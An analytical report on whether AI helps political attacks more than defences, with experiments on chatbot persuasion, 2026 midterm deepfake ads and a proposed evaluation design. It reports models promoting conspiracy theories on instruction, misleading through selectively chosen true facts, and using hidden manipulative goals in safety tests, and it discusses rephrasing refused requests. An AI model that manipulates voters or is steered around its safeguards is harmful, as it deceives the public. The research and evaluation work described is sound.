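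Articles and chatbots reduced belief in the rumors by similar amounts, but few people read the articles, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. It did not compare AI with human writers. Linegar and colleagues report finding no evidence in their earlier work that AI-written prebunking was less effective than human-written prebunking.

AI's clearer advantage here is speed. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) describes a fixed prompt that a team can combine with official information to answer each new rumor. According to Caltech's *Using AI to thwart election misinformation*, the system could produce new articles quickly without further human review. Reyes's campaign could use such a prompt with county board minutes, but skipping human review would be unwise because an error in a rebuttal would give Whitlock something new to attack.

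### One model arguing both sides

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of accusation against defense with the same AI. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned to an AI that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The attack advantage on this measure is 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.0 to 4.0, so there may be no advantage.

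The damage was also reversible. The researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. A candidate's rebuttal would probably work less well, because in this study the correction came immediately and the people responsible for the deception admitted it.

Telling standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims helped the defense. Under that instruction, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. Part of the reason is that in about 15 percent of the conversations where the AI was supposed to argue for the theory, it did not, and often argued against it instead. But the AI could still raise belief in a false theory with mostly accurate claims, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the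 context. Whitlock's clinic ad uses the same method, so a rule against false statements would not stop it.

Reyes also can't rely on AI companies to prevent false attacks, because a dishonest campaign could choose a model that will produce them. In a later experiment, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a conspiracy theory even when instructed to promote it, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always promoted it.

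The defense did much better at changing what people would share. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for a theory, no model increased the proportion willing to post in support by more than about 9 points. The researchers suspect that people are more careful about what they post than about what they believe, because sharing something false can hurt their reputation. This advantage would probably be smaller in the clinic race, since few people would be embarrassed to share a criticism of a real vote.

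### Replies to hostile comments

Some attacks are abusive and contain no claim worth checking. Researchers use "counterspeech" to mean replies that challenge such attacks or try to calm the conversation. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had versions of Llama 2, an older language model, answer 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. Nearly 4,800 people rated a selection of the replies.

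Tailoring the replies helped only when the method was simple. Raters who saw only the comment and the reply thought the AI answered the commenter better when its prompt included the previous messages and the commenter's posting history. Versions trained further on forum conversations or examples of counterspeech did worse than the basic model, and some of their replies were toxic. Raters also considered angry replies less persuasive, which is a reason for Reyes's campaign not to answer insults with insults.

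These ratings are guesses about how someone else would react. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which tailored AI replies made users more toxic, while generic warnings reduced hateful posts. A campaign that automates personal replies to its critics could therefore make them angrier. It may be more useful to aim the replies at voters reading along, but participants in the ratings study did not report whether the replies had changed their own opinions.

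### Calling the AI biased

An opponent can also attack the AI instead of answering what it says. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds in three rounds of messages. Beforehand, some participants read that its training data favored the other party's views. A stronger version added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party and details of his donations or public statements.

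Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale without any message, by 0.93 after the milder message, and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the messages reduced the effect by 23 and 28 percent. The share of people who completely abandoned the mistaken view was 34 percent without a message and 22 percent with the stronger one. People who saw the stronger message stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more. The messages were also accurate, so an attacker doesn't have to lie to weaken an AI defender.

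Warnings can also weaken an AI attacker. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political issues with an AI that was trying to change their views. Some first read a warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. The researchers estimate that such warnings cut the change in attitudes by 48 percent. The reduction looks smaller in points, about 2 on a 100-point scale, compared with an average change of 8.4 without a warning.

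The two experiments seem to have produced different results for general warnings. DiGiuseppe and Robison also told one group that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, without naming a side, and this had almost no effect. The wording probably explains the difference, since their message described an imperfect tool, while Orchinik and Rand's described one that someone might be using to manipulate the reader. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect, but that experiment could easily have missed a reduction of 28 percent.

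Suppose Whitlock's chatbot lowers Reyes's rating by 4 points, and Reyes's chatbot restores 75 percent of that loss. If telling voters that a chatbot is biased reduces its effect by 28 percent, Reyes's final rating also depends on which chatbot they are told is biased.

| Chatbot voters distrust | Initial loss for Reyes | Share repaired | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.00 | 75% | 1.00 |
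| Reyes's | 4.00 | 54% | 1.84 |
| Whitlock's | 2.88 | 75% | 0.72 |
| Both | 2.88 | 54% | 1.32 |

Distrust of both chatbots weakens them equally, but it leaves Reyes worse off than distrust of neither because Reyes had a good rebuttal and loses much of its benefit. If the rebuttal had originally repaired less than about 58 percent of the damage, the same distrust would have helped Reyes. Whitlock can also avoid distrust of the attack by running it as an ordinary television ad and calling only Reyes's chatbot biased.

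Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning worked about as well as one that also revealed which side the AI would argue for. This gives Reyes one advantage, since Reyes could warn voters about political chatbots without knowing what Whitlock's chatbot is telling them in private. But participants read the warning just before the conversation, and a warning seen weeks earlier might be less effective.

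The 28 percent figure may also be too high for a campaign's own chatbot. Most people in the experiment's control group did not have strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics, so an accusation of bias could damage its reputation for neutrality. Voters already expect Reyes's chatbot to favor Reyes, so they may discount what it says from the start, and calling it biased would tell them little.

### From corrected beliefs to a candidate's recovery

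The finding most likely to apply to a candidate is that relevant evidence changes beliefs about a charge. None of these experiments measured whether the candidate's rating would also recover. With the 2020 fact-checks, opinion moved much less than belief. At the same ratio, an AI rebuttal that lowered belief in the clinic charge by 12 points would improve Reyes's rating by less than 0.6 points, though a little-known local candidate might recover more.

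The participants had also agreed to take part, and many of them spent several minutes with a chatbot. Suppose 2 percent of the people who see Whitlock's attack would chat with Reyes's AI, and 30 percent would read a written reply. If the reply is 79 percent as effective per person as the chat, its total effect is 0.30 × 0.79 ÷ 0.02, or about 12, times as large. Even a reply a tenth as effective per person would have a larger total effect than the chat. Reyes should therefore probably use AI to write a clear answer that many people will read before spending money on a chatbot.

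## AI-made attack ads in the 2026 US midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first elections in which American campaigns spent heavily on AI-made ads. According to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), the Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. The midterm ads reached people who had not signed up for a study and who also saw the replies, the news coverage and the rest of the campaign. The midterms are therefore more realistic than any of the experiments, but the ads' effects are much harder to determine.

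### The counts and what they miss

The Wesleyan Media Project published its first count in late May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). It listed 33 ads, 20 of which had first run since the beginning of April. The project updated the count in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and Rogelberg reports the figures through October 11. The highest total comes from Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, a brief summary of a report by the journalism institute Poynter. Deck doesn't say who did the counting, so that total, in the last row of this table, may not be comparable with the others.

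| Count | AI ads found | Spending | Republican share of ads | Ads without an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | Over 70% |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million | 90% | Not given |

Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, told Rogelberg that Republicans used AI more because their party views it more favorably, so their voters are less likely to object. Shuham (2026) adds in the Washington Post article *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* that Democrats were trying to benefit from public anger about the data centers that run AI.

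The sums are small compared with total campaign ad spending. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports that in October the tracking firm AdImpact put that total at more than $10 billion. Even the $187 million is less than 2 percent of it. If AI-made ads had been twice as persuasive per dollar as other ads, they would still account for less than 4 percent of advertising's total persuasive effect. They could have had a large effect only in the races where sponsors concentrated them.

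All the Wesleyan counts are minimums. The staff found ads through news reports, AdImpact's reports, AI labels and their own viewing. No federal law requires a label, and an ad scripted by a chatbot looks like any other ad. Michael Franz, another co-director, said in May that the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. One deepfake they caught in the Maine governor's race showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

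Labeled ads are easier to find, so the true share without a label is probably higher than 70 percent. But the rise from 52 percent in May is weak evidence that campaigns became more secretive. The staff had only just begun their own checks of ads in May, and those checks can find ads that a search for labels would miss. Better detection probably also explains some of the growth in the number of ads, but it can hardly explain the jump from almost nothing in 2024.

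### How many of the ads were attacks

These figures don't separate attacks from promotions and contrast messages, and nobody seems to have published a count that does. Journalists' descriptions suggest that attacks were common. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes attack ads showing candidates in compromising situations that never happened. The New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), reports that Republicans used AI to show their opponents beside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton.

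Other AI-made ads promoted the candidate who paid for them. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes two from California. One showed Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman, and the other showed Steve Hilton, who ran for governor, as a gladiator before a cheering crowd.

Even if someone sorted the Wesleyan list by tone, it would probably overstate the share of attacks, because a fake video of an opponent with a pile of cash is more likely to make the news than an AI-made sunrise behind a smiling candidate.

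A large share of attacks among AI-made ads also wouldn't show that AI had made campaigns more negative, because outside groups attack far more than candidates do. In fall 2024, 71 percent of outside groups' ads and 29 percent of candidates' ads were pure attacks. If outside groups made 70 percent of the AI-made ads and candidates made the rest, about 58 percent (0.7 × 71 + 0.3 × 29) would be pure attacks at those rates, even if AI had no effect on tone. Researchers would have to compare AI-made ads with other ads from the same kind of sponsor and, because Republicans made most of the AI-made ads, from the same party.

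### The fabricated videos of James Talarico

The best-documented case is the US Senate race in Texas between James Talarico, a Democratic state representative, and Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general. At least three ad sponsors showed voters an AI-generated version of Talarico.

In an ad by the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, an AI-generated Talarico read his old tweets aloud. The tweets were real, but Shuham reports that the fake Talarico added invented comments, such as "this one is touching." A faint watermark in the corner disclosed the use of AI.

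Over several days in the spring, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made ads showing events that never happened. PolitiFact reports that in one, Talarico seems to call Jesus "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past and warns them not to make eye contact.

Paxton's own campaign released a video in September in which Talarico appears to rewrite the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary and creates six genders. By the end, he is drawing his own face in crayon on an open Bible. Dale Leal writes that a notice about AI appears 20 seconds in. If many viewers missed it, as many participants did in the New York University experiment, Paxton avoided some of the penalty for using AI.

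Journalists disagree about how much of Paxton's video was false. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated, Shuham describes quotes taken out of context, and Dale Leal says that Talarico had made the remarks before. If the words were real and only the scene was invented, a fact-checker could say that the scene never happened but could not reject the charge that Talarico holds unusual views on religion and gender. The attack would then be protected from fact-checking in much the same way as Whitlock's clinic ad, which relies on a real vote.

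The use of real tweets also makes it hard to say what AI contributed, because the Senate committee could have shown the tweets as text or hired an actor to read them. To measure AI's added effect, researchers would have to compare those versions with the one using the artificial Talarico, and either include the invented comments in all the versions or leave them out of all of them.

Advertising budgets are a poor guide to how many people saw Paxton's video. Advertisers spent more than $112 million on the Texas race from September 8 to 27, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). Paxton's campaign spent almost nothing, apart from about $800,000 coordinated with the party. Many viewers therefore probably saw the video in social media posts or news reports that the campaign didn't pay for. Reports that explained the video was fake also repeated its accusation, possibly to people who would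 not otherwise have seen it.

### Talarico's reply

Talarico denied the charge and attacked Paxton for making it. According to Rogelberg, he said, "They are lying about a candidate in this race," and added that he had tried to ban deepfakes through legislation. Earlier, in Instagram remarks quoted by Shuham, Talarico accused his opponents of "firing up their data centers" because they had no real attacks, and said that even the most advanced AI couldn't invent Paxton's actual scandals.

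This resembles the reply that looked most promising for Reyes, which was to answer the charge while accusing the attacker of dishonesty. The use of AI made that accusation easier, because Paxton's own label confirmed that the scene was artificial. Using AI also gave Talarico an unpopular subject to talk about, which an ordinary attack ad with the same quotes would not have done. A Gallup poll that Rogelberg cites found that 70 percent of Americans, including 63 percent of Republicans, opposed building data centers in their area.

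However, the replies that Rogelberg and Shuham quote focus on the fabrication and don't explain Talarico's original remarks. A voter could agree that the Bible scene was deceptive and still dislike what he had said about gender. Ridout similarly warned that an ad may influence voters even if they recognize it as AI-made.

Ridout raised another harm to targets, who may spend their time fighting misinformation instead of presenting their plans. An attack's residual effect doesn't include that loss. Suppose Reyes loses 3 points to the clinic attack and wins them all back with a rebuttal, but the rebuttal replaces a promotion that would have gained 2 points. The residual effect is zero, yet Reyes is 2 points worse off than if Whitlock had never attacked. Talarico may have reduced this loss by also criticizing Paxton in his reply.

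Another Texas Democrat, Vikki Goodwin, who was running for lieutenant governor against the incumbent, Dan Patrick, filed a police report about a video that Patrick's campaign had posted. It showed a convincing fake Goodwin at a football game cheering for a "soda tax, brisket tax, happiness tax". Texas law bans publishing or distributing deceptive deepfakes meant to influence an election, but only within 30 days of the election. Patrick's spokesperson told The New York Times that the videos were parodies and that none had appeared within that period.

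The 30-day limit is a smaller gap than it seems if the damage from a fake fades as quickly as it did with the fake Nancy Pelosi video. The damage from a fake released just before the ban took effect would have had about two weeks to fade before early voting began on October 19. But in a real campaign, supporters can keep sharing a fake and opponents can keep complaining about it, so its effect might last longer than that of a video people saw once in an experiment.

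### A Kentucky primary with the opposite result

Talarico won. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, lost his primary in May after an AI-made attack ad targeted him. According to The Washington Times (2026), the ad showed him holding hands with two Democratic representatives, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, and checking into a hotel. It presented the supposed three-way affair as a betrayal of Trump. Massie said the ad "reeks of desperation" and accused its makers of hoping that older voters wouldn't realize it was an "AI-generated lie".

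The Kentucky case alone might suggest that fabricated attacks work, but the Texas case might suggest the opposite. The targets' replies don't explain the difference, since both men publicly called the videos fake.

Trump's endorsement of Massie's challenger, Ed Gallrein, was a bigger problem for Massie than the ad. The ad's message to Republican voters was that Massie had betrayed Trump, and Trump himself sent them much the same message by endorsing Gallrein. Advertisers spent $33 million on the primary, almost $10 million of it in the final week. A voter who turned against Massie in May could have been responding to the endorsement, ordinary ads or Massie's record.

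AI-made ads also attacked Gallrein, according to PolitiFact's list of sources. Massie lost the Kentucky race and Gallrein won, so mentioning only the ad against Massie makes such attacks look more successful than they were.

The two races were also different kinds of election. Primary voters can't choose by party, so a new accusation might matter more to them than to general election voters. But Massie's loss and Talarico's win are the opposite of what the Southern California experiment found, where attacks backfired in primaries and helped in general elections. Either the AI-made ads were unusual or, more likely, other factors decided these two races.

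### What an election result can't show

Talarico's win shows only that the ads didn't sway enough voters to defeat him. They could still have swayed some. Suppose Whitlock runs a deepfake against Reyes and loses by 3 points. The deepfake could have had no effect, or it could have narrowed a larger loss.

| What the deepfake did | Whitlock's margin without it | Effect on the margin | Final margin |
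|---|---|---|---|
| Won votes | −6 | +3 | −3 |
| Nothing | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Caused more backlash than damage | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Voters and journalists see only the last column. They can't tell which row is right, because nobody can observe what Whitlock's margin would have been without the deepfake.

Paxton would probably have struggled in Texas anyway, because 2026 was a good year for Democrats across the country. Republican sponsors made 80 to 90 percent of the AI ads, so a national swing toward Democrats would make the ads look ineffective even if each one had helped a little.

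Comparing Talarico with other Democrats on the Texas ballot would remove most of the effect of the national swing, because the same people voted in every statewide race. If Talarico did worse than the others, the ads might be one reason. But a deepfake also targeted Goodwin, an obvious choice for comparison, and any gap could also reflect differences between Paxton and the other Republicans.

That difference could be large. Paxton had been indicted for securities fraud but never convicted, and Senate Republican leaders had considered John Cornyn, the senator he beat in the primary, the stronger candidate, according to Fortune (2026). Talarico was strong enough that polls showed a close race in a state that usually votes Republican. Campaigns have more reason to attack strong opponents than weak ones, so the targets of AI-made attacks may win more often than other candidates even if the attacks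 hurt them.

Fortune reports that Talarico and his allies spent nearly $30 million on ads between the May runoff and early September, while groups supporting Paxton spent less than $3 million. A political fund associated with Trump then put $10 million into the race. Outside groups paid for 82.5 percent of the $112 million spent later in September, when Republicans were outspending Democrats in Senate races nationally. Paxton's Bible video came out in the same month as this surge in spending, so any change in the polls that autumn could have come from the video or the spending.

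The Texas race was also not a contest between an attacker and a defender, because Talarico brought up Paxton's scandals when he replied. The Wesleyan Media Project found that federal ads in the 2026 general election discussed government ethics more than in any election cycle since at least 2012, and that pro-Democratic ads were much more likely to do so. Paxton's legal history was an obvious subject for such ads. If conventional attacks on his ethics helped Talarico win, the result would support attack as a strategy, but not AI-made attacks.

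Hilton's AI-made gladiator ad promoted him, and he also lost. His loss doesn't show that positive ads don't work, because a Republican running for governor of California was likely to lose with any ad.

### Expert opinion and the missing tests

Before the election, Reuters reported that political strategists and experts considered the ads effective (The Express Tribune, 2026). Franz told the Post that persuasion often depends on an ad's emotional impact and that AI offers creative ways to create it. His example was an Ohio ad that showed an AI-generated Sherrod Brown, a Democrat trying to return to the Senate, as a guest who wouldn't leave a birthday party.

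These opinions are weak evidence of persuasion. Some strategists earn money from making ads, and Swayable's tests showed that even people without a financial interest are poor judges. Judgments after the election that the ads failed have the same weakness, and the commentators also knew who had won.

Vote counts could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare neighboring counties in different television markets, as earlier studies of attack ads did, and test whether Talarico did worse where more of the AI-made ads ran. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis yet, and it would be difficult because many of the ads ran online or on streaming services, which don't follow the borders of television markets. Places that saw more of the AI-made attacks probably also saw more ordinary Republican ads, so researchers might mistake the effect of the whole campaign for the effect of AI.

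A randomized test would avoid that problem, and the ads still exist. Researchers could show the Talarico videos to people in other states who know little about him, although this would measure first impressions more than how Texans reacted after months of campaigning. Campaigns may already have run such tests privately, but the Swayable archive that researchers analyzed has no Republican ads, and Republicans made most of the AI ads in 2026.

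## How to test a language model for an attack advantage

Unlike the midterms, tests of language models use random assignment, but no published test seems to have randomly assigned a model to attack, promote or rebut. Such a test could use existing technology but would need different comparisons and many more participants.

### What current tests measure

Chen and colleagues compared seven models in two studies with 19,145 people. The second study, in November 2025, tested four of the models on 6,157 people. Each chatbot argued against the participant's view on the minimum wage or on college tuition for immigrants. The table shows how many percentage points the models moved people, compared with a group that had no such conversation.

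| Model | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against it | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 11.8 |

Every model moved people much further when it argued for a policy than when it argued against one. If criticizing a policy resembles criticizing a candidate, the models might be better at promotion than at attack. But the gap could also come from the participants, because the models argued for a policy only with its opponents and against it only with its supporters, who may be harder to persuade. Or it could come from the politics of the arguments, since arguing in favor meant taking the more liberal side on both issues.

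The researchers also had an AI model rate the strategies used in 4,790 conversations. Chatbots that challenged or rebutted participants more were less persuasive. Each extra point on a five-point rating of this strategy was associated with 0.33 points less movement on a five-point attitude scale. Rebuttal may annoy people, or stubborn participants may have given the chatbots more to rebut.

These participants had agreed to a conversation about politics, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can persuade people during ordinary use. They recruited registered voters in three states to use a custom chatbot for everyday tasks and, after four weeks, randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of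 universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered an opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end, people in one of them each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no measure of support for a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Low exposure explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 among people the covert arguments reached. Fading could explain some of the rest, since the researchers measured the open conversation's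 effect immediately, before it had time to fade. They had planned a later survey to test this but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

In the open conversations, the chatbot arguing against basic income moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations, and the one arguing for it moved opponents by 0.22. Chen and colleagues instead found larger effects from arguing in favor. Which side has the advantage therefore seems to depend on the issue and the audience.

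### Company frameworks and EU rules

AI companies disagree about whether to test for persuasion before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the company's process for tracking severe risks. OpenAI said it would rely instead on its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, a policy researcher at RAND Europe, suggested in Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators.

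OpenAI has since written a *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with newer rules in California and the European Union. It covers persuasion again, now as "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference. But the framework sets no capability levels for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was also preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework in August.

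OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release. Unlike a survey experiment, monitoring can show how many people ask a model for attacks on candidates. But it doesn't measure how voters react to the finished ad, and it misses campaigns that run an open model on their own computers.

Google DeepMind tests models for manipulation before release. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a critical level for models that could cause severe harm by substantially changing people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) adds lower warning levels for some other risks, such as help with biological weapons, but not for manipulation. A model that gave attackers a modest advantage would probably not reach the critical level.

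The company's test is closer to what an attack evaluation needs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and a comparison group read one-sided information cards. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behavior. Counting the harsh lines in AI-written attacks therefore can't replace measuring how voters react to the attacks.

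xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. A November 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed Anthropic's capability thresholds as covering weapons, AI research and autonomy, with none for persuasion, though Anthropic may have changed them since.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code also lists "offence-defence balance" as a source of risk, but describes it in terms of how many people might misuse a model and how able and motivated they are. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission has been able to enforce the law behind the code since August 2. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.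 The EU's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

OpenAI's framework, Google DeepMind's framework and the EU code do not distinguish between attack and defense, so a company could follow all three without learning whether its model writes better attacks than rebuttals.

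### Eleven groups of voters

An evaluation of the clinic race would randomly assign voters to one of eleven groups.

| What voters read | Groups | What the groups show |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated article | 1 | Ratings without any campaign message |
| Whitlock's attack, by a human or by AI | 2 | Damage to Reyes and backlash against Whitlock |
| Whitlock's promotion, by a human or by AI | 2 | What Whitlock could gain without attacking |
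| Reyes's rebuttal alone, by a human or by AI | 2 | Whether a reply hurts Reyes among voters who missed the attack |
| The attack, then the rebuttal, in every pairing of human and AI | 4 | The attack's residual effect |

Everyone would rate both candidates from 0 to 100 before reading, just afterward, and again about six weeks later. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations. If a company allowed only that minimum, the evaluation would end before the last survey.

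The key quantity is the difference in AI uplift between attacks and defenses. For promotion, it is

**(AI attack − human attack) − (AI promotion − human promotion)**

with each term measured as the net effect on the sponsor's margin. A positive result means that AI helps attacks more.

This comparison also matters if the clinic story is stronger than the hospital story, because that strength raises the results of both the human and the AI writing about the clinics. It mostly cancels out when researchers subtract one result from the other. It doesn't cancel completely if AI multiplies the effect of good material, so researchers should still use a pretest to choose stories that are about equally strong.

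For rebuttals, the four groups that read both messages provide the comparison. Suppose they show these gains in Whitlock's margin, compared with the group that read an unrelated article:

| | Human rebuttal | AI rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| **Human attack** | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| **AI attack** | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Switching from a human to an AI attack adds 0.8 points to Whitlock's gain, whether a human or an AI writes the rebuttal. Switching from a human to an AI rebuttal subtracts 0.6. When both sides switch, Whitlock's gain rises from 1.0 to 1.2, so AI helps the attacker slightly. If the bottom-right number were 0.5 instead of 1.2, AI rebuttals would be unusually good at answering AI attacks, and testing the two messages separately would not have revealed this.

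### Writing comparable messages

Human and AI writers should work from the same fact sheet, with the same limits on length and number of claims. Independent checkers should confirm that the messages are equally accurate. Otherwise, an AI attack might outperform a human attack because it makes ten claims instead of three, or because some of its claims are false.

Giving everyone the same five facts will also make AI's uplift look too small if its main strength is finding more facts. A second, open version of the test could give both writers the public record and a deadline, then let them choose their material. The matched version would show whether AI writes more persuasively, while the open version would better estimate how much a campaign would gain from using AI. If AI favored attack only in the open version, it would probably be because AI finds damaging facts more easily than flattering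 ones.

The human writers should be skilled. AI has already out-persuaded skilled people, so comparing it with amateurs would exaggerate its uplift. The human and AI messages should also have the same format, unlike in Chen and colleagues' first study, which compared a video with chatbots. Written messages are the easiest to start with because thousands of voters can read the same human text, while a chat experiment needs a human persuader for each conversation.

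Voters shouldn't be able to tell which messages AI wrote, because an AI label can lower ratings of the sponsor. To include that penalty in the test, researchers could label both attacks and promotions in a separate set of groups.

A single race can't support a general conclusion. The evaluation should cover local and national contests, incumbents and challengers, and well-known and unknown candidates. Democrats should attack Republicans as often as Republicans attack Democrats, and each candidate should be the sponsor in half the trials. Balancing the trials this way would avoid the benchmark's problem, that the direction of the argument always matched one side of politics.

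### When the model refuses

Chen and colleagues recorded only one refusal in their second study, when Claude presented both sides instead of arguing for one. Models may refuse more often when asked to criticize a named person. If a model writes every promotional message but refuses to write many attacks, the measured attack advantage depends on how researchers handle the missing attacks.

Suppose a model refuses 40 percent of requests for attacks, and the attacks it does write improve the sponsor's margin by 3 points. It never refuses to write a promotion, and its promotions improve the margin by 2 points. Leaving out the refusals gives an attack advantage of 3 − 2 = 1 point. If each refusal counts as no message, and so no gain, the advantage is 0.6 × 3 − 2 = −0.2 points.

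An evaluation should report both figures, because the first describes what the model can do if someone gets around its safeguards and the second describes what a campaign gets from the released product. The EU code already calls for giving evaluators access to the versions with the fewest safeguards, which would help them measure the first. Researchers should also allow the same number of attempts for each kind of message. If they rephrase a refused attack request five times but accept the first promotional message, they put more effort into getting good attacks.

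A model can also follow an instruction only weakly. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot matching instructions to argue for or against basic income. It raised the subject in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when arguing for the policy but only 1.8 when arguing against it. Its arguments against often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits, while its arguments in favor usually left out the drawbacks. An attack on Reyes that opens with a compliment might persuade fewer people than a promotion without reservations, but it might also cause less backlash, so researchers should record the softening but keep these messages in the results.

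### How ignoring backlash can reverse the result

An evaluation that rates only the candidate each message is about could lead to the wrong conclusion. For example, an AI attack that is harsher than the human one might do more damage to Reyes but also make voters think less of Whitlock, and the evaluation would not measure the effect on Whitlock.

| Message | Change for Whitlock | Change for Reyes | Net effect |
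|---|---|---|---|
| Human attack | −1.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| AI attack | −3.0 | −4.5 | 1.5 |
| Human promotion | +2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| AI promotion | +2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

If researchers look only at Reyes's rating after the attacks and Whitlock's after the promotions, AI adds 1.5 points to the attack's effect and 0.5 to the promotion's, a difference of +1.0 that makes AI seem to favor attack. When they measure the net effect instead, AI reduces the attack's value by 0.5 points and still adds 0.5 to the promotion's. The difference is then −1.0, so AI favors promotion.

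Measuring only Reyes's rating can also understate the uplift from AI. If AI made Whitlock's attack sound fairer but no more damaging, Reyes's rating would fall by the same 3 points with or without AI. Researchers would report no uplift, although Whitlock would gain from the smaller backlash.

### How many people and messages

The main comparison uses four groups, and random error in each makes the result less certain. The number of people needed in each group is

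**4 × *s*² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²**

In this formula, *d* is the smallest difference the evaluation should be able to detect, and *s* is the residual standard deviation, a measure of the variation in people's answers that their earlier ratings don't explain. The 1.96 comes from using a 5 percent test, which has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. If *s* is 15 points and *d* is 1 point, the calculation is 4 × 225 × 7.84 = 7,056.

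| Difference to detect | People per group | Four main groups | All eleven groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 784 | 3,136 | 8,624 |
| 2 points | 1,764 | 7,056 | 19,404 |
| 1 point | 7,056 | 28,224 | 77,616 |
| 0.5 points | 28,224 | 112,896 | 310,464 |

Testing only whether AI attacks beat human attacks by 1 point would take two groups of 3,528 people, or 7,056 in total. Testing whether AI helps attacks 1 point more than it helps promotions would take four times as many people.

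The smaller samples are unlikely to be enough. In the 2024 US election experiment, a chatbot conversation moved the average participant by about 1.4 points, so a 3-point difference between two kinds of uplift is implausible in a similar race. With 784 people per group, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 2.1 points on either side of the estimate, so a company that found no significant difference could not rule out an attack advantage large enough to decide many elections. The smaller test might still be useful in local races, where effects can be larger.

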